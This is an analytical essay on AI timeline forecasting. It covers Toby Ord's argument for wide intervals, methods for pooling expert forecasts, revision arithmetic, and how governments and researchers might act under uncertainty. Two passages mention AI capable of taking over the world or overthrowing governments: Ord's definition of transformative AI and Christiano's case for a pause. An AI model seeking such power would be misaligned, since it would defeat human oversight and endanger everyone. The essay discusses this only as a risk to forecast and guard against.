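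## How wide an interval should be and how to act on it

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will transform the world, so forecasters have to justify how wide their intervals are by argument. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a detailed case for very wide intervals in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). Ord thinks the usual debate over whether AI timelines are short or long is a distraction, and that most people should hold a broad distribution and plan for the whole range.

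### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Informed people disagree by decades about when anything like this will arrive. In early 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

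Ord then argues that nobody can safely assume the others are wrong. Anyone with a narrow range has to believe that equally well-informed people are very unlikely to see the matter more clearly, but among equals the other person does so half the time. The experts also come from several fields, and no one person is well placed to judge all their evidence.

Many of these experts have wide distributions themselves. Daniel Kokotajlo is known for expecting AI early, but when Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a median of 2030. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such an AI would exist by then. Ord also cites a set of leading forecasts from 2023, all with 80% intervals at least 50 years wide.

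Ord's own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, or about 2029 to 2126. Most of that width is on the late side, since the interval starts nine years before the median and ends 88 years after it.

### Muehlhauser's bounds

Luke Muehlhauser argued in 2013 that no one should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. One reason was that many events could speed AI up or slow it down, and nobody knew which would happen or in what order. His article for MIRI lists a breakthrough in neuroscience, a race between governments like the one after Sputnik, an end to steady improvement in computer chips, a collapse of society, and a decision not to build AI.

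Counted from 2013, the rule requires at least a 30% chance that AI will arrive after 2043 and at least a 30% chance that it will arrive before 2113. This excludes confident forecasts of early or very late arrival, but it doesn't require a wide interval, because someone who was certain that AI would arrive in 2070 would satisfy both conditions.

A smooth curve through Ord's median and interval gives about a 58% chance of arrival before 2043, which the rule allows. If the 30 years start in 2026 instead, the chance is 71%, just over the limit. Kokotajlo's distribution, which Ord quotes, gives a 76% chance by January 2037, which breaks the rule from either starting point. Muehlhauser based the bounds on what people knew in 2013, so a forecaster with 13 more years of evidence has no reason to keep them.

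### Combining experts who disagree

Disagreement among experts doesn't always lead to a wide interval. It depends on how the forecaster pools their distributions. Suppose one expert gives an 80% interval of 2027 to 2031 for some ability, another gives 2035 to 2055, and both distributions are bell curves. Their medians are 2029 and 2045. Three ways of pooling them give very different results:

| Forecast | 80% interval | Width |
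|---|---|---|
| Early expert | 2027 to 2031 | 4 years |
| Late expert | 2035 to 2055 | 20 years |
| Average of the probabilities | 2027.6 to 2051.6 | 24 years |
| Average of the end points | 2031 to 2043 | 12 years |
| Geometric mean of the probabilities | 2026.8 to 2032.4 | 5.5 years |

For each date, the forecaster averages the two experts' probabilities that AI will have arrived by then. The early expert gives 90% for 2031 and the late expert about 4%, so the average is about 47%. The resulting interval is wider than either expert's.

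Averaging the two experts' end points gives an 80% interval of 2031 to 2043, which lies entirely between their medians. The early expert gives only a 10% chance that the true date falls in that interval, and the late expert gives a 36% chance. If either expert is well calibrated, the interval's chance of containing the true date is far below 80%.

To take the geometric mean, the forecaster multiplies the two experts' probabilities for each date, takes the square root, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The early expert gives almost no chance to the 2040s, which nearly removes those years from the pooled forecast whatever the late expert thinks. This method gives the most weight to the most confident expert, so it is risky when experts tend to be overprecise.

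The best way to combine experts' forecasts depends on why they disagree. If two people take noisy measurements of the same quantity, a value halfway between them is a good estimate. But experts on AI often disagree about how AI progress works. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil said that he and Kokotajlo differed mainly over whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research for a long time without more computing power. If they can, superhuman AI may come very soon, and if they can't, it may take decades. A date halfway between the two forecasts would fit neither case, so it is better to average the experts' probabilities. Ord suggests doing this with forecasts that Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra made in 2023.

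Two end points are still not enough to describe the average of the probabilities. In the example, the interval runs from 2027.6 to 2051.6, but the pooled forecast gives only about a 5% chance to the years from 2033 to 2037. A planner who saw only the end points might prepare for those unlikely years.

Murphy and colleagues averaged probabilities in this way for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Across all the questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 49% of the total variation came from individual experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and 51% from disagreement between experts. If variation is measured by variance, the pooled distribution's standard deviation is about 1.43 times a typical expert's, so a panelist who gave every colleague's view the same weight as their own would need an interval about 43% wider.

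Experts sometimes disagreed widely. A quarter of them gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%. Pooling forecasts can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so when most forecasters expected too little progress on benchmarks, the average of their distributions was also too low.

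### Whether the experts are equals

One objection to Ord is that some experts deserve more trust than others. In Todd's review, superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than AI experts did, so someone who takes that record seriously should give more weight to the people who expected fast progress.

Unequal weights don't narrow the interval much unless they are extreme. These are the results of averaging the two experts' probabilities with more weight on the early one:

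| Weight on the early expert | 80% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2027.6 to 2051.6 | 24 years |
| 80% | 2027.2 to 2045.0 | 18 years |
| 90% | 2027.1 to 2032.9 | 6 years |

Even a forecaster who trusts the early expert four times as much as the late one needs an interval of 18 years. To justify a narrow interval, a forecaster has to be about 90% sure that the late expert is wrong. At that weight the interval suddenly narrows, because the late expert's dates fit almost entirely into the 10% of probability beyond its upper end.

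Todd's review can't support that much confidence. It covers short-range questions whose results tended to be correlated, so it amounts to only a few independent tests, none of them about when human-level AI will arrive. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, found that each group had different weaknesses and that none of their forecasts seemed especially reliable.

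Late dates are also a common expert view. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panelists would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as an affordable commercial system that outperforms a very good professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. An expert with these views has an overall median in the late 2050s and an 80% interval that ends after 2100. These experts have underestimated AI before, which is a good reason to expect AGI earlier than they do, but not to nearly ignore their view.

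### When deference hides evidence

People who defer to one another can lose information. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 80%. The average of their estimates is 80%. But each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by four, so someone who had both would reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. When experts have separate evidence, they should share it before averaging their estimates.

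Deference can also make a group appear more certain than it is. Suppose every member of a panel like Murphy and colleagues' moved their median halfway toward the group's before answering, but kept their range just as wide. The variance due to disagreement would fall to a quarter, and the pooled distribution would become about 21% narrower, although nobody had learned anything. A later forecaster who saw the experts agreeing would have a false reason to be confident.

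This objection applies to how people might carry out Ord's advice, and forecasters can avoid the problem by publishing two distributions. One would show what they conclude from their own evidence, and the other what they believe after considering everyone else's views. Other people could pool the first distributions without counting the same opinions twice, and each forecaster could use the second for planning.

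### Whether so wide a range is useful

People like answers that are informative as well as correct, so a range of 3 to 100 years may seem useless to a planner. Ord imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to an intelligent policymaker, who concludes that the forecaster has "no idea when it will happen". Ord considers this a better summary than the median of four years, which nearly everyone would take to mean between three and five. If four years passed and it hadn't happened, people might also dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with them.

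Dividing the distribution into periods that matter for a decision makes it more useful. Ord does this with US presidential terms. Kokotajlo's distribution gives a 28% chance that AI will match top experts before the current term ends in January 2029, 35% during the next term, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. If officials in early 2026 had been considering a safety law that would take effect in January 2029, this distribution would have given it a 28% chance of coming too late.

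Two forecasters who both give an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years for an AI milestone could put the chance of it arriving within ten years at anything from just over 10% to just under 90%. Critics are therefore right that a very wide interval is a poor guide, but narrowing it without better evidence would only hide the problem. The remedy is to ask forecasters for the probability of arrival by particular dates.

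How precise the dates need to be depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues think the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 matters little to policymakers in practice, compared with the general shift of forecasts toward earlier dates. That seems wrong for anything that takes a few years to prepare. The two dates also fall in different presidential terms, and Ord considers AI's arrival in one term a very different scenario from its arrival in the next.

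### The case for narrowing the range in late 2026

Important evidence has appeared since Ord published his curve, on which transformative AI had only about a 4% chance of arriving before 2028. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's group expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that could do all white-collar work arriving before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

Other people also moved their dates earlier. Ord had cited Patel as having a broad distribution, with a median of 2032 for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030.

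In his discussion with Kokotajlo on November 27, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He gave up to a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Some of the gap between medians of 2027 and 2040 comes from different definitions, since AI could surpass human AI researchers years before machines automated all work.

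Tadepalli explains why the new evidence may not settle the argument between them. METR's report on Anthropic was about how far AI has automated AI research. Many people who expect superintelligence to arrive late doubt that such automation would quickly lead to it, because AI would still need data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. The report contains no evidence on that point, so it can justify a narrower interval for when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive, but not for when AI will surpass people at everything.

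A forecaster who gives Kokotajlo and Erdil equal weight should put the chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 35% or a little more. That is a large change from a distribution like Ord's, but mostly at the early end. With half the weight on Erdil's view, an 80% interval for full automation can't end before the date by which Erdil is 80% sure it will have happened, which must be later than 2040. The evidence from 2026 supports moving the whole distribution earlier and giving much more probability to the next few years. It supports a narrow range only for someone with good reason to give views like Erdil's less than about 10% of the weight.

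Kokotajlo's past revisions are another reason for caution. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, and by August it was November 2027. A forecaster who expects to make large revisions should already have an interval wide enough to allow for them. More exactly, if a forecaster's beliefs are consistent, the variance of the distribution equals the expected sum of the squares of all future changes in its mean. Kokotajlo's two changes were about 1.4 and 0.6 years, if the medians are a fair substitute for the means. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 1.5 years. Someone who expected another eight months of equally large revisions would need an 80% interval of about four years, even if nothing else were uncertain. Kokotajlo's interval in August was only about three years wide. Two revisions are weak evidence,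 but they suggest his interval was a little too narrow.

### Acting before the uncertainty is resolved

Ord warns officials against two ways of misusing a wide distribution. One is to pick whichever date in the range is most convenient. If experts say the volcano next to a town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor can't ignore it just because they also say it may not erupt. The other is to wait until the experts agree. They probably won't agree until transformative AI has nearly arrived, and by then only hasty and crude responses will be possible.

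People often don't need to agree on a probability to agree on what to do. A precaution is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent multiplied by the chance that it will be needed. A $1 billion precaution that would prevent a $10 billion loss is worthwhile at any probability above 10%, so Erdil's 20% and Kokotajlo's 50% lead to the same decision. This may be why both think that the world needs a serious plan for superintelligence and that the United States should stop antagonizing China, whose cooperation a treaty would require.

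More drastic measures need a higher probability of danger to justify them, so the forecasts matter more. Kokotajlo's group wants AI companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced systems, while Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also wants a pause. He thinks there is about a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, companies will build superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year. Although he thinks this probably won't happen, the possible harm is so great that he wants companies to stop until they have much better security and safety methods.

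### Hedging and slow projects

Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of advanced AI by preparing for it more than its probability alone would justify, because the world would be least ready in that case. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. But people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting on an early date.

If transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2035, the United States will have held two more presidential elections by then. Other companies may lead the field, China may have built a strong chip industry or invaded Taiwan, and high unemployment may have changed which AI laws voters will accept. Plans that depend on today's officials and companies will be less useful, and people who staked their reputations on an earlier date may have lost their influence.

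Later arrival also leaves time for projects that start slowly, such as founding a research field, training students or building an organization. Ord once thought it was too late to write another book about AI risk. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect, and he sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. If the book would be worthless in that case, its expected value is still about 80% of what it would be if the book were certain to come in time.

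The same calculation works for other projects and other distributions. This table shows how much of a project's expected value remains if it is worth nothing once the AI in question has arrived. The figures for Ord come from the smooth curve, and those for Kokotajlo come from the distribution that Ord quoted:

| Date the project pays off | Value left with Ord's distribution | Value left with Kokotajlo's distribution |
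|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 91% | 72% |
| January 2033 | 70% | 37% |
| January 2037 | 54% | 24% |

A project that pays off in January 2033 is worth choosing if it would do at least 1.4 times as much good as the best quick alternative under Ord's distribution, or at least 2.7 times as much under Kokotajlo's. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. If someone's best option takes five to ten years, he guesses that it will still be the best about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. That guess is plausible with Ord's distribution but much less so with the earlier dates Kokotajlo's group gave in November.

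### How much effort early arrival deserves

Some readers accepted Ord's broad distribution but still thought most people should concentrate on the possibility that AI arrives early. They argued that an hour of work does more good in that case because early arrival is riskier, fewer people are working on the problem now, and a world much like today's is easier to plan for. They also expected this work to remain useful if AI came late, whereas work aimed at a distant date would help little if AI came soon.

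Whether most of the effort should go to preparing for early arrival depends on how likely early arrival is and how much more good the work does in that case. Suppose that within each case, early or later arrival, every doubling of effort adds the same benefit. The best split is then proportional to each case's probability multiplied by the value of working on it. If early arrival has a 20% chance and work on it is three times as valuable, the weights are 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for early arrival and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for later arrival, so early arrival should get 43% of the effort. With a 50% chance, the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, and early arrival should get 75%.

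Ord puts the chance of arrival within five years at about 20%, so work on early arrival would have to be more than four times as valuable as work on later arrival to deserve most of the effort. At 50%, it would only have to be slightly more valuable. A reader who made the case for early arrival put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, so much of the disagreement with Ord may be about the probability. Either way, some effort should still go to the less favored possibility, because the first people to work on it can do the most good.

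Preparing for an early date can also do harm. Another reader complained that AI companies use short timelines to justify racing ahead, arguing that responsible developers need to be in the lead. Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasts of fast progress attract money and talent, which may speed up AI. They compare this with Moore's Law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target that the whole industry worked to meet.

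### When governments should reassess

Governments have to decide how much to spend on a danger that may be near or far off. Sarma and colleagues give arguments for and against preparing early. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, the early preparations will at least have produced useful expertise. But badly designed early rules could protect large companies from competition and slow defensive uses of AI, and a small chance of catastrophe could seem to justify almost any precaution.

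One proposal is for governments to start with measures that would be useful however soon AI advances, such as hiring technical experts, building the capacity to test AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. Support for research should also continue whatever the forecasts are. Security measures should depend on what AI systems can do in tests before companies release them. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, but governments need to set up retraining programs and unemployment insurance in advance because these take years to build.

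Sarma and colleagues also advise governments to choose triggers, observable events that would make them reconsider their plans. Two examples are AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume AGI is far away. But Sarma and colleagues advise against making the response automatic. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and policy changed little each time, partly because people disagreed about what the results meant.

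A trigger is useful only if it comes early enough. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR found in May 2026 that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes with 80% success. Reaching tasks of two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take 4.7 more doublings. If each doubling takes four to four and a half months, as the AI Futures Project estimated in April, AI will complete tasks of that length around the start of 2028. Kokotajlo's group expects a superhuman AI researcher before then. A government that takes this forecast seriously needs an earlier trigger, such as tasks of two working days, which AI would reach in early 2027 at the same pace. It would also have to check AI's progress more than once a year, since Sarma and colleagues think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI came in the late 2020s.
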